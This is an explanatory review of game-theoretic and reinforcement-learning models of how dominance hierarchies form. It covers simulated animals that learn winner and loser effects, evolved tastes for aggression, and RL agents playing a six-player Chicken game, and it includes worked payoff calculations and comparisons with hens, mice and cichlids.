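An animal does better by persisting against an opponent that gives up after one loss, and by giving up early against a very persistent one. Kura and colleagues found that giving up when three fights behind is the only rule that is the best reply to itself. Two animals that both follow it average 2.89, less than the 3.20 they would get if both gave up after a single loss. They can't agree to fight less, because either could then gain by holding out longer. However, an animal that gave up one fight too early or too late would lose only 0.02, which corresponds to about 2% of its RHP, so real animals could vary a good deal without losing much.

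At this equilibrium, pairs fight about seven times on average. A third stop after the minimum of three fights, more than half stop within five, and about 97% stop within 20. When the loser gives up, it would still win 35% of further fights.

The gap keeps widening after that. An animal that wins the first three fights and then meets no resistance in the other 17 meetings ends up with an RHP of 67, while its opponent's is 7.3. Kura and colleagues concede that such growth is unrealistic if the meetings go on for much longer than the fighting. But some growth of this kind would solve the problem of the rebellious subordinate. In a pure convention, a subordinate always has an even chance of winning a rebellion. Here its chance falls every time it loses a fight or gives way, reaching 10% after those 20 meetings. A biologist who tested the two animals then would find that the dominant one was a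 much better fighter, and might conclude that it always had been.

The zebra cichlid experiments by Chase and colleagues can help distinguish these explanations. If rank in a pair rested only on a convention about the last result, two fish that had forgotten each other should be as likely to swap ranks as to keep them. In 94% of the isolated pairs, the same fish dominated again after two weeks apart. So either the fish remembered each other, or one of them was the better fighter. The result does not show whether that fish was better from the start or became better by winning.

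How long the animals fight also depends on what they gain from winning. To represent scarce resources, Kura and colleagues tried a second payoff, in which each animal's success depends on its share of the pair's total RHP instead of on its own RHP alone. The stable rule was then to give up only when five fights behind, because weakening the opponent increases an animal's share. With this payoff, an animal should fight at first even if winning doesn't increase its own RHP, just to weaken its opponent. Kura and colleagues cite an experiment in which greylag geese fought more when their food was less dense. This agrees with the model, but hungry geese might also fight more because each grain is worth more to them.

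Neither payoff separates a drive for dominance from a desire for food, because RHP represents everything an animal could gain by fighting. Animals do well under the first payoff by becoming strong, and under the second by becoming stronger than their rivals. The second payoff comes closer to rewarding rank itself, and it produces longer fights.

Kura and colleagues could not calculate the equilibrium for larger groups, so they simulated it. They put animals with thresholds from 0.1 to 1 into 10,000 groups, let each group have 200 contests, and had the animals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs for 10,000 generations. Often a single threshold took over, and where several survived, they report the average. In three of the four cases they compared, animals in groups of four evolved to give up earlier than animals in pairs. A stubborn animal in a group of four can lose to three opponents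 instead of one. But in the main example, with 10% gains and losses, the threshold in groups of four was 0.6, which is also stable for pairs.

The evidence from farms is mixed. In one experiment, pigs fought less in groups of 24 than in groups of 6. Brown hens pecked one another most in the smallest of four flocks, but white hens in another experiment were more aggressive in larger groups.

### Fighting to find out

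Some of this fighting might come from not knowing who is stronger. Przepiorka, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *How dominance hierarchies emerge from conflict*, argue that uncertainty about ability is a crucial cause of conflict in small groups of people. In their account, conflict then shows who is more able and establishes who dominates and who submits. They turned this argument into a game-theoretic model and tested its predictions experimentally.

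The argument is close to the one Hall and colleagues made for animals, and it predicts a different effect of information than the idea of a convention between equals does. If people fight to find out who is stronger, telling them everyone's ability in advance should prevent many of their fights, especially when the abilities are far apart. But two people who learn that they are exactly equal still don't know which of them should give way. If they fight over a prize worth less than an injury, uncertainty about ability can't be the reason, and an arbitrary cue visible to both should help them more than any further information about their strength.

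## Simulated animals that learn their rank and evolve

When animals learn how strong they are by fighting, natural selection can shape what they learn from each fight. An animal may accept too low a rank if it gives up after one bad fight, or get badly hurt if it never gives up. In *The Evolution of Social Dominance through Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Leimar simulated animals that learn during their lives whom to fight and whom to yield to. They inherit traits that affect this learning, such as how fast they learn and how aggressive they are at first, and these traits evolve over many generations.

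Like Van Doorn and colleagues, Leimar asked whether winner and loser effects would evolve, but his simulated animals differ in fighting ability and use simple learning rules instead of calculating exact probabilities. Leimar and McNamara say they prefer such rules partly because much of what a social animal has to predict is other animals' decisions. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, and every member's behaviour changes as it learns.

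### How an animal learns whom to fight

Leimar's animals use actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward the next round against an opponent will bring, and the actor sets how likely the animal is to be aggressive. After each round, the animal compares the reward it got with the critic's estimate. If it was aggressive, it becomes more likely to be aggressive again when it did better than expected and less likely when it did worse. The critic's estimate also moves towards the actual reward. An animal that expected 0 and got −0.5 for being aggressive will become less aggressive, but once it has learned to expect −0.5, the same result no longer changes its behaviour.

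Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, use the same kind of learning. In each round, an animal either acts aggressively or submits. Its preference for aggression is the sum of three parts:

preference = f × general weight + (1 − f) × opponent weight + γ × observation

The general weight is what the animal has learned from all its opponents, and the opponent weight is what it has learned from its current opponent. Its degree of generalisation is f, which lies between 0 and 1. The observation is a rough impression of how its ability compares with the opponent's, and γ sets how strongly it reacts to that impression. About half of the variation in these impressions comes from real differences in ability and the rest is error, so an animal can't rely on them alone.

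A logistic rule turns the preference into a probability of being aggressive:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−preference))

A preference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a preference of 2 gives 88%, and a preference of −2 gives 12%.

The animal perceives a reward, v, whenever it acts aggressively. If its opponent is aggressive too, they fight, and each also perceives a penalty. Apart from some random variation, this is

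penalty = e^(opponent's ability − own ability)

An animal that submits gets neither the reward nor the penalty. The penalty is 1 when the two animals have equal ability. If their abilities differ by 0.5, the penalty is 0.61 for the stronger animal and 1.65 for the weaker one. A difference of that size is common, because abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

If v is 0.9, a round of fighting brings the stronger animal 0.29 and the weaker one −0.75. The weaker animal's preference for aggression falls until the animal mostly submits. From then on the stronger animal gets the full 0.9 without a fight, so it has no reason to become less aggressive. The two now have a dominance relationship, although neither has any notion of rank.

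### From one opponent to the next

An animal with f = 0 would learn about each opponent separately, while one with f = 1 would learn nothing about particular opponents. At intermediate values, what an animal learns from one opponent partly carries over to others.

Suppose an animal has an even chance of being aggressive towards a stranger, then loses to a different animal, which lowers its general weight by 1. If f is 0.2, its preference for aggression towards the stranger falls by 0.2, and its probability of being aggressive drops from 50% to 45%. If f is 0.8, the probability drops to 31%. This loser effect makes the stranger more likely to win, although the animal is no weaker. Wins produce a winner effect in the same way.

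Leimar's simulated animals evolved to recognise individuals and to learn from contests they watched, but they generalised only slightly from one opponent to another. This makes sense in a group whose members differ, because losing to the strongest member is little reason to yield to the weakest. Leimar and Bshary add that in the 2021 model very strong winner and loser effects slowed or even prevented the formation of hierarchies, especially in larger groups. A likely reason is that two animals that had both beaten others would keep fighting, while two that had both lost to others would both submit.

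The evolved loser effects were stronger than the winner effects, which agrees with experiments on real animals.

### When rank decides who breeds

Leimar and Bshary then varied how much an animal's reproduction depends on its rank. They simulated populations of 2,000 groups, each with eight animals of one sex that compete and eight of the other sex that do not. Each competitor has a random fighting ability that its offspring do not inherit. Each pair can have up to ten contests per season. A contest ends when one animal has been aggressive and the other submissive for a set number of rounds in a row, or when both keep submitting. The survivors then breed, and their offspring scatter across the groups, so group members are not relatives.

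Fighting causes damage that builds up over the season. The penalty formula sets the damage from each round, which is 1 point for each animal when the two are equal. Twenty-five points lower an animal's fighting ability by 0.5 and give it a 1% risk of dying before it can breed, so for most animals the greater danger is becoming weak. A weakened animal takes more damage in its next fight, which weakens it further. If an animal starts 0.5 weaker than its opponent, the difference grows to about 1.2 after 20 rounds, and the weaker animal then takes twice as much damage per round as at the start. Leimar and Bshary warn of a "cost explosion" for weak animals that keep fighting.

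Each group of eight produced 16 offspring, an average of two per competitor. Rank decided who had 20%, 50% or 100% of them, depending on the population. Leimar and Bshary combined each of these shares with four ways of dividing it among the ranks, from a steady decline with rank to everything for the top animal, for a total of twelve cases. If all eight animals survive and the top animal takes the whole rank-based share, the other seven leave no offspring when that share is 100%. When it is 20%, every animal has 1.6 offspring on average, and the top animal has 3.2 more. For each case, they ran at least 100 simulations of 5,000 generations each to find the settings at which evolution stabilizes.

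Hierarchies formed in all twelve cases. The vast majority of pairs settled their relationship in their first contest, so most fighting happened early in the season. The correlation between rank and fighting ability averaged between 0.85 and 0.89, except when only the top rank brought extra offspring. In those cases it was between 0.75 and 0.80, because the order among lower-ranked animals mattered less and so depended less on their fighting ability.

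Animals fought more when a larger share of offspring depended on rank and when most of that share went to the highest-ranking animals. Middle-ranking animals usually fought the most rounds. The lowest-ranking animals often took the most damage, because they fought stronger opponents and lost more strength in each round. The top animals took less damage, which agrees with studies of injuries and wound healing in baboons.

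Leimar and Bshary also ran simulations in which fighting did no damage. No hierarchies formed because animals kept fighting instead of submitting, and their reproduction no longer depended on their ability. They did not publish the data from these runs, but the result is what the Hawk–Dove game predicts when C is smaller than V. In these simulations, competition did not produce dominance unless fighting caused damage, even though the animals could learn, recognise one another and remember their fights.

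In another set of simulations, fighting could harm an animal only by killing it. Animals generally fought more, and many more of them died. But Leimar and Bshary had also made each point of damage five times as likely to kill, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra deaths came from the extra fighting. They suggest that in nature, fighting animals may stop because they are becoming exhausted or injured, long before they are likely to die.

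### Opting out

To measure winner and loser effects, Leimar and Bshary matched each surviving animal with an inexperienced stranger of the same fighting ability. The survivors had recovered from their injuries but kept what they had learned. Those from the top ranks won more than half of these contests, while those from the lower ranks lost much more often than they won. The loser effect was considerably stronger than the winner effect.

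The loser effect was strongest when rank decided only a small part of reproduction and the top animal took all of that part. A weak animal in such a population has little chance of the 3.2 extra offspring but can have 1.6 without fighting, so it does best to give up early and stay healthy. Some low-ranking animals submitted in their first contest with certain higher-ranking ones and never fought them. Leimar and Bshary call this an opt-out loser effect. When each step up in rank brings a few more offspring, animals near the bottom can still gain by fighting, and they evolve much weaker loser effects.

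In this model, a strong loser effect can be an adaptation because it keeps weak animals out of fights that they have little reason to join, even though an animal that has lost to one opponent might still beat another. Comparing species could test this. Loser effects should be strong, and the lower end of the hierarchy poorly defined, in species where a few top animals take most of the benefits that depend on rank but subordinates can still breed. The lifetime reproduction of low-ranking animals is hard to measure, and Leimar and Bshary say that researchers need more data on it. Field studies often include pairs that no one has seen interact, but this is weak support for the prediction because observers may have missed their contests.

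### A taste for aggression

The animals in these models breed only after all their contests are over, so they can't learn that high rank leads to offspring. Their only reward for aggression while they are learning is v, which they inherit. In effect, v is an inborn taste for aggression, much like the pecking-lust that Schjelderup-Ebbe thought he saw in his hens.

The strength of this taste can evolve. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, report the values it reached in six cases, using populations of 500 groups of eight. The cases differ in whom an animal competes with, and in half of them damage from fighting also made an animal a worse parent. Under purely local competition, each group produces the same number of offspring whatever its members do to one another, so an animal can gain by reducing its neighbours'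 share. Under purely global competition, an animal's number of offspring depends only on the resources it obtains itself, so it gains nothing by reducing what its neighbours get.

The last column gives the proportion of randomly chosen opponents against whom a round of fighting would bring more reward than penalty. The calculation uses v and the spread of abilities, and ignores the random part of the penalty and any earlier damage.

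| Competition | Damage harms parenting | Evolved v | Opponents worth fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | no | 0.82 | 39% |
| Half local | no | 0.93 | 46% |
| Local | no | 0.95 | 47% |
| Global | yes | 0.57 | 21% |
| Half local | yes | 0.74 | 34% |
| Local | yes | 0.94 | 47% |

All six values are below 1, the penalty for fighting an equal, so the animals find fights between equals slightly unpleasant on average, even though they like being aggressive. This helps a hierarchy form, because if v were well above 1, two equals would both find fighting each other rewarding, and neither would have a reason to learn to yield.

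Local competition raised v and led to the evolution of interference, in which dominant animals keep subordinates from mating or feeding even when this does them some harm. Interference makes high rank more valuable and low rank worse. Similarly, in Kura and colleagues' earlier model of pairs, animals fought longer when success depended on their share of the pair's total strength.

Harm to parenting lowered v from 0.82 to 0.57 under global competition. It made almost no difference under local competition, probably because an animal's rivals also suffer this harm and only its success relative to theirs matters.

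Animals in the population with the weakest taste for aggression fought about a tenth as much overall as those in the population with the strongest. They also reacted more strongly to an opponent's apparent strength (their γ was 2.50, compared with 0.68). If an opponent they had never met looked much stronger, two standard deviations above an even match, they would submit in the first round 36% of the time, compared with 1% for animals in the more aggressive population.

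In all six cases, however, the animals started life so aggressive that they would attack a stranger that looked equally strong between 98% and 99.6% of the time. This may be one reason losing affects these animals more than winning does. Suppose an animal starts with a preference of 4.8, which makes it aggressive 99% of the time. If wins raise that preference by 5, the animal can hardly become more aggressive, but if losses lower it by 5, the animal will submit more than half the time.

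Leimar and Bshary suggest that their results may explain why females in many social species fight less than males, since females may often compete more globally and lose more as parents when hurt. They cite an experiment on cleaner fish, which feed by picking parasites off other fish. Females injected with testosterone became more aggressive towards subordinate females and spent less time with the fish they clean. This supports the assumption that aggression takes away from other activities. But hardly anyone has measured how local competition is in real species, so the proposed explanation for the sex difference remains untested.

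These simulations give only limited evidence that selection adds a drive for dominance, because Leimar and Bshary gave their animals no reason to be aggressive other than v. With v at 0, aggression could only bring penalties, and the animals would learn to submit to everyone. Some positive v was therefore almost bound to evolve once high rank led to more offspring. The models don't compare animals that have a taste for aggression with animals that learn from the food they win.

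The results are more informative about the strength of the taste, which rises when rank is worth more and falls when injuries do more harm. One could therefore regard v as an inherited estimate of what winning is worth, which substitutes for offspring that come too late to learn from. An animal with such an estimate would still act as though it valued aggression for itself. In the earlier study by Leimar and Bshary, top-ranking animals fought hard when matched with equally strong strangers, although these contests did not affect how many offspring they would have. A hen that did the same could fairly be said to have a drive for dominance.

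Some evidence suggests that contests between real animals involve the brain's systems for reward and punishment. *Neural circuits regulating social dominance implement a strategy predicted by evolutionary game theory* (2026), a preprint on fighting in male fruit flies, describes a circuit that includes dopamine neurons known for their role in learning from bad experiences. Activating the circuit made flies give up quickly, and silencing it disrupted the onset of defeat. Activating dopamine neurons that signal reward made flies more likely to win. These results fit a model in which perceived reward and penalty control fighting, but they don't show that flies value fighting beyond what they can gain from it.

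### Why selection distorts what learners value

Evidence from animals that can learn from what they actually win and lose would make a stronger case for an added drive. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) studied such animals in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*. The animals receive the actual payoffs of a game after every round, but each inherits a bias that can make some payoffs feel larger or smaller than they are. The researchers found that these biases readily evolve, although one might expect selection to remove them because an animal that misjudges its payoffs should make worse choices.

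They explain this with a simple game. Five animals each choose one of two actions, and each earns as many points as there are others choosing the opposite action. If all of them choose at random, each earns 2 on average. Now suppose that one animal always takes the second action, while the other four learn from their payoffs. The second action has become more crowded, so the learners take it less often. They stop adjusting when both actions pay them equally. If p is the probability that a learner takes the second action, this happens when

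3p + 1 = 3(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/3. The stubborn animal now meets an average of 4 × 2/3 learners taking the first action, so it earns about 2.67. The learners still earn 2. The stubborn animal does better because its consistency teaches the others to leave it the less crowded option.

The same thing can happen in a contest. With V = 4 and C = 10, an animal that learns from its payoffs will eventually yield to an opponent that always plays hawk, because fighting brings −3 on average and yielding brings 0. The permanent hawk then gets 4 every time. A bias can make an animal always play hawk. If it overvalued the prize by a factor of 1.6 and underestimated injuries by the same factor, it would perceive V as 6.4 and C as 6.25. It would therefore keep fighting even a committed hawk, and a rival that judged the payoffs more accurately would learn to yield first. If the bias became common, though,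 biased animals would often meet and injure each other.

An unbiased learner doesn't discover the benefits of stubbornness because it responds to immediate rewards. Fighting feels bad at the time, and the learner doesn't connect it with the opponent yielding ten rounds later. Leimar and McNamara had described the same limitation in 2019 in animals that contribute to a joint project. Selection favoured those that overestimated the burden of contributing, because they contributed less and their partners made up part of the difference. Natural selection acts on an animal's total success, including what it gains by changing how others behave, so it can favour a distorted sense of reward that compensates for what learning overlooks.

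McNamara and colleagues tested this reasoning in several games. In one, birds in a flock of ten can search for food or scrounge what others find. The population evolved towards a bias that made scrounged food feel about 11% more valuable than the same food found by searching. In a game with two equally good feeding sites, selection favoured animals biased towards one site or the other, although the average animal had no reason to prefer either. When the simulated birds in the scrounging game reproduced asexually, the population split into three types, with some overvaluing scrounged food, some overvaluing food they had found and the rest nearly unbiased.

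The evidence for a bias towards aggression is less direct. In the Hawk–Dove game, selection again moved the population towards a particular level of bias, but it only very weakly favoured a split into different types. McNamara and colleagues also cite their earlier studies of games in which one action is more considerate of others. Learners in those games evolved to overvalue the rewards of the less considerate action, which in a contest would be playing hawk. Such a taste for aggression would truly add to the value of the prize, and it would evolve because rivals learn.

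The argument depends on small, stable groups. In larger groups, each animal's behaviour has less effect on what the others learn, and McNamara and colleagues found that the pressure towards different types was weaker. Group size might matter less if animals could recognise each other, a possibility the researchers did not model. Their learners have one set of preferences for all opponents, but a stubborn hen whose flock recognised her could teach each rival to avoid her in particular, however large the flock.

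Learning also affected the evolution of fighting ability. McNamara and colleagues modelled a Hawk–Dove game in which fighting ability could evolve and poor fighters did better outside contests. Without learning, the population settled on a single best level of ability, but with learning, poor fighters could invade and form a distinct group that quickly learned not to play hawk. Their advantage was larger if they were also born reluctant to fight. In such a population, some animals would yield because they had lost early, and others because they had inherited little fighting ability.

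## Chicken Coop: reinforcement-learning agents trained only on score

Leimar's simulated animals inherit a taste for aggression and get a rough impression of each opponent's strength. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, left out both. Their agents all have the same abilities, start untrained, and learn only from the points they score in a simple game. Hemelrijk and Leimar wanted their simulations to behave like real animals, while Rachum and colleagues were looking for the simplest assumptions under which a hierarchy would still form.

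### Six agents and four payoffs

The agents play Chicken, which has the same structure as the Hawk–Dove game when injuries cost more than the prize is worth. These are the payoffs to the agent in the row:

| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −10 | 5 |
| **Dove** | −2 | 0 |

When two hawks meet in this game, both lose 10 points, so the agents have no fighting ability to discover and no subordinate can overturn a relationship with one lucky win. Sharing is also less efficient than in the earlier games. This is easier to see after adding 2 to every payoff, which changes no decision. Yielding to a hawk then earns 0, an unopposed hawk gets 7, and two doves get 2 each, so the doves together get only 4 of the 7 points that one hawk could have taken.

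Chicken Coop extends this game to a group. In each episode, six agents are split into three random pairs, and each pair plays one round. An agent sees only its opponent's ID number, not how their earlier meetings went or what the other pairs are doing.

Each agent has its own neural network, a set of adjustable weights that turns the opponent's number into a probability of playing hawk. Rachum and colleagues trained the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The networks update after every 512 episodes, during which an agent meets each of its five opponents about 100 times. Because an episode lasts only one round, an agent never learns to accept a loss now for a later gain.

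Rachum and colleagues trained 300 such populations. Agents played only against members of their own population, so each population could develop its own hierarchy.

### When a pair counts as ranked

Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent as the share of their rounds together in which it plays hawk. They call the difference between two agents' aggressiveness towards each other their rapport. The name is a little misleading, since high rapport means that one agent is much more aggressive than the other. If A plays hawk against B 90% of the time and B plays hawk against A 10% of the time, their rapport is 0.8. A pair has a dominance relationship if its rapport is above 0.55.

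This threshold is fairly low. If one agent in a pair played hawk 80% of the time and the other 20%, the pair would pass with a rapport of 0.6 but still fight in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of its meetings. Two agents with no order between them would fight slightly less often, as the next calculation shows. The agents seem to have become much more consistent than the threshold requires, because their overall aggressiveness settled near evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1, as happens when each agent nearly always plays hawk against some opponents and nearly always plays dove against the rest.

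### Why equal learners split into hawk and dove

Rachum and colleagues don't derive why two identical learners should end up behaving differently, but the reason follows from their payoffs. Suppose the opponent plays hawk with probability y. Playing hawk then earns 5 − 15y on average, and playing dove earns −2y. Hawk is therefore better than dove by

5 − 13y

An agent should become more aggressive if y is below 5/13, or about 38%, and less aggressive if y is above it. When both agents play hawk 5/13 of the time, neither can gain by changing. They then fight in 15% of meetings and average −0.77 points each.

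Two learners are unlikely to stay there. Suppose A plays hawk slightly more often than B. A then faces the gentler opponent, so hawk scores higher for A than for B. A therefore becomes more aggressive relative to B. This gives B more reason to yield, so aggression scores even higher for A.

A simple learning rule shows how fast this can happen. At each update, let both agents change their probability of playing hawk by 0.01 times the current advantage of hawk over dove. If x and y are the two probabilities, the new gap between them is

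(x − y) × (1 + 0.13)

so it grows by 13% with every update. Their average meanwhile moves towards 5/13. Two agents that start almost equal would develop like this:

| Updates | A plays hawk | B plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 49% |
| 10 | 45% | 38% |
| 20 | 51% | 28% |
| 30 | 78% | 0% |
| 35 | 100% | 0% |

At first both agents become less aggressive, because both are fighting too much. B then continues to become less aggressive, while A becomes more aggressive again. PPO changes policies by a more complicated rule, but the payoffs push it the same way. Two agents would avoid the split only if they were perfectly equal, which random starting weights and random play make practically impossible.

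Once the pair has split, A earns 5 per meeting and B earns −2. The average per agent rises from −0.77 to 1.5, but B is worse off than before. B keeps yielding because fighting back against a committed hawk would earn −10. The reward includes nothing for rank, and neither agent prefers its role for the rank it carries.

The argument holds even if two doves waste none of the prize. If they earned 1.5 each, as much as the average under dominance, the advantage of hawk would be 3.5 − 11.5y, and a small difference would still grow. However, the argument requires learners to remember what they have learned. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) analysed two learners in a Hawk–Dove game in which old experience gradually loses its influence. Based on that analysis, we should expect learners that forget nothing to split completely. With mild forgetting, one should become more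 hawkish than the other, but neither should become perfectly consistent. With enough forgetting, the two should stay equal, because they lose small differences faster than the payoffs can enlarge them.

### Three hundred hierarchies

In their shorter conference version, Rachum and colleagues report that all 300 populations converged to a dominance hierarchy. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible hierarchies. The populations settled on 248 of them, and the most common appeared in only three populations.

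Only 17 of the 248 distinct hierarchies contained cycles, and none of those 17 appeared in more than three of the 300 populations. At least 249 populations, or 83%, were therefore linear. If each pair had settled its relationship by a coin toss, 2.2% of the populations would have been linear, or about 7.

How often hierarchies repeated also suggests that an agent's number gave it no advantage. Six agents can form 720 linear hierarchies. If each of the 17 hierarchies with cycles appeared once, the other 283 populations were linear. Spreading those at random over the 720 possibilities would give about 234 different hierarchies, and Rachum and colleagues found 231. Chance apparently determined each agent's rank, but it doesn't explain why most of the hierarchies were linear.

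In a linear hierarchy, an agent's average score depends on how many of the other five it dominates:

| Dominates | Average points per meeting |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2.0 |

Without a hierarchy, each agent would average −0.77. The second-lowest agent does slightly better than this under the hierarchy, even though it yields to four of its five opponents. Only the lowest agent does worse.

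### Why the hierarchies are linear

The argument about pairs explains why every pair splits into a hawk and a dove, but not why the hierarchies are linear. If an agent learned about each opponent separately, the 15 pairs would split independently, and only about one population in 46 would form a linear hierarchy. So what happens in one pair must affect what happens in others.

The most likely source is the network. An agent uses many of the same weights for all its opponents, so an update that makes it more aggressive towards one can make it more aggressive towards the others. This resembles the generalisation in Leimar's models and produces the same result as a winner effect. An agent that has begun to play hawk successfully against B starts with a small advantage against C, which learning then enlarges.

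A second possibility is that random starting weights made some networks slightly more aggressive than others towards all opponents. If these early differences decided which agent dominated in most pairs, the agents would rank in order of initial aggressiveness, much as animals might rank in order of strength.

Rachum and colleagues' results don't separate these explanations, but two experiments could. One is to train the same six starting networks again with different random pairings, much as Chase and colleagues reunited their cichlids after two weeks apart. If the networks formed the same hierarchy each time, their starting weights would be the main cause. The other is to replace each network with a table that has an independent entry for every opponent, which would remove the carry-over. Pairs should still form dominance relationships, but most groups should contain cycles.

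The payoffs alone don't produce the linearity, because a cycle is just as stable as a line in Chicken Coop. In a cycle of three, each agent is already making its best move against both of the others.

### Comparisons with hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with 14 groups of four white Leghorn hens that observers had watched for two days. They plotted average aggressiveness by rank for both and noted that both hens and agents tended to keep their positions, whether high or low. They acknowledged that the methods differed considerably.

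This comparison is weak evidence of a deeper similarity. It includes only the populations with a linear hierarchy and averages all agents of the same rank together. In a linear hierarchy, the agent that dominates four others plays hawk against four of its five opponents, the next against three, and so on. The levels are therefore evenly spaced by definition once every pair has a clear dominance relationship. Real hens can depart from this pattern, as the second-ranking hen in the Chicago flock did.

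To compare where cycles occur in the hierarchies of mice and agents, Rachum and colleagues trained 30 populations of 12 agents. The mouse data came from earlier observations of 20 groups of 12 males over 22 days. For each rank, they calculated how often a single individual held it rather than several tied in a cycle. In both mice and agents, cycles were least common at the top and bottom of the hierarchy.

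Much of this pattern would appear in almost any hierarchy that is nearly linear. Suppose a group of 12 has one cycle of three neighbouring ranks, equally likely to fall anywhere. The cycle has ten possible positions. Only one of them includes the top rank, while three include any given rank from third to tenth. The middle ranks are more likely to be tied simply because they have neighbours on both sides.

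Rachum and colleagues also chose the learning rate for this comparison to make the agents as similar to the mice as possible, setting it 15 times as high as in the main experiment. The match shows that Chicken Coop can produce cycles in roughly the same places as mice do, but it would have been more convincing if they had chosen the learning rate in advance.

### What happens without recognition

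To test whether agents need to recognise one another, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They trained ten populations at each of 11 levels of accuracy, from always correct to completely random. Rapport rose as identification became more accurate. Since only accuracy varied, this is good evidence that recognition helps hierarchies form in Chicken Coop.

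Agents that can't recognise anyone have to treat all opponents alike, but they don't all have to behave the same way. Two permanent hawks and four permanent doves would be an equilibrium. A hawk would meet the other hawk a fifth of the time and a dove the rest of the time, for an average of

(1/5) × (−10) + (4/5) × 5 = 2

A hawk that switched to dove would average −0.4. A dove in the same group averages −0.8 and would average −1 as a hawk. No agent can gain if it alone switches, though a dove would lose only 0.2.

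An observer would see a dominance relationship in 8 of the 15 pairs, because each of the two hawks beats each of the four doves. But the two hawks would fight whenever they met, and the doves would be unranked among themselves. The group's average payoff would be 0.13, compared with 1.5 in a full hierarchy. An agent in a middle rank needs to play hawk against some opponents and dove against others, and recognition lets it do this.

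Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*, found a similar division into roles in a much larger population. They placed 10,000 learners on a grid, and each played Snowdrift, or Chicken, with its nearest neighbours. The agents used Q-learning, in which a table stores the estimated value of each action in each situation. Each agent chose one action for all its neighbours, knowing only its own last action and how many neighbours had cooperated.

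On a square grid with four neighbours each, the agents formed large chessboard patterns of alternating hawks and doves. This was impossible on a triangular grid, because at least two of any three mutual neighbours must share a role. There, either two-thirds of the agents became doves or two-thirds became hawks, depending on the payoffs. Ding and colleagues' agents therefore settled into stable, unequal roles without identifying one another. Each agent had the same role towards everyone it met, so no chain of ranks could form.

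### How newcomers learn an old hierarchy

A hierarchy in Chicken Coop can persist after some of its members are replaced. Rachum and colleagues trained ten populations until each had a stable hierarchy, then moved some of the experienced agents into a group with untrained agents, which took the numbers of the missing ones. After training the newcomers, the researchers checked how many of the relationships between two newcomers matched those between the agents they had replaced.

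With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Four newcomers form six pairs, so each group's result must be a multiple of one-sixth, and the median presumably means that five of the six relationships matched.

The experienced agents took no part in contests between newcomers, and newcomers could not watch them, so they could affect how two newcomers behaved towards each other only through their own contests with each one. Suppose the experienced agents had ranked second and fourth in the old hierarchy. Both play dove against the newcomer with the top agent's number, which learns to play hawk against them. One plays hawk and the other dove against the newcomer with the third agent's number. Both play hawk against the other two newcomers, which learn to yield. If what the newcomers learn carries over to other opponents, they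 start contests with each other at different levels of aggression, in the same order as the agents they replaced, except that the order of the bottom two is left to chance.

This account predicts a result close to the one Rachum and colleagues found. Suppose two newcomers always end up in the old order if an experienced agent ranked between them, and otherwise settle their relationship by a coin toss. With two experienced agents chosen at random from a linear hierarchy of six, an average of 75% of the newcomers' relationships would match the old order, with a median of five out of six. The experienced agents would only need to pass on how they behave towards each number.

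The result is also the best evidence that what an agent learns from one opponent affects how it behaves towards others. If the agents learned about each opponent separately, the experienced agents would not influence relationships between newcomers, and the match would be about 50%.

Rachum and colleagues describe the experienced agents as enforcing the hierarchy. When a newcomer plays hawk against a superior, the superior usually plays hawk too, and the newcomer loses 10 points, which teaches it to yield. But the superior also loses 10 points, and it plays hawk because doing so usually earns 5, whether or not it also punishes anyone. If a newcomer played hawk more than 5/13 of the time, the superior would score higher by yielding, and could learn to do so if it was still learning. Rachum and colleagues mention training only for the newcomers. If the experienced agents no longer learned,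 they could not learn to yield, and the newcomers would be the ones to adapt in every conflict.

The numbers also make this kind of transmission easier than it would be among animals. An experienced agent treats a newcomer with number 3 as the old agent 3. A hen that joins a flock doesn't look like the bird she replaces, so the flock has no reason to give her that bird's rank.

Rachum and colleagues suggest that the process could continue indefinitely, with the newcomers in one population serving as the experienced agents in the next, but they do not report trying this. If each step preserved 80% of relationships and the errors were independent, 68% of relationships would match the original ones after two steps and 61% after three, close to chance. A longer series would need more experienced agents at each step or some way of correcting errors.

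### How much the design decides

Rachum and colleagues say that their hierarchies emerge without explicit programming or intrinsic rewards, meaning rewards that a designer adds for something other than the score. This description fits the agents, whose reward includes no bonus for dominating anyone and whose learning algorithm was not made for studying animals. But the game contains a prize that only one agent can take in full and a fight that is worse for both than yielding. The Hawk–Dove game already predicts that one of two opponents should yield under these conditions. The experiment also shows that ordinary learning agents can find such an arrangement on their own, and that groups of them usually find a linear one.

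The design also excludes turn-taking, the main alternative to dominance. If two agents took turns playing hawk, each would earn 5 in one meeting and −2 in the next. They would average 1.5, the same average as a pair under dominance, but neither would get −2 every time. Chicken Coop's agents can't take turns because they don't know what happened in their last meeting. Their only record of the past is in their weights, which change slowly and only after hundreds of rounds.

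Without memory or a shared signal, equal treatment is much less rewarding. If both agents play hawk with probability x, each averages 3x − 13x². This is highest, at 0.17, when both play hawk about 12% of the time, and even then either agent could gain by playing hawk more often, so the arrangement isn't stable. The agents could therefore settle into an unequal arrangement that averages 1.5 or an equal one that averages 0.17 at best. An experiment in which agents could see which of them took the prize last time would be a fairer test of whether learners tend towards dominance.

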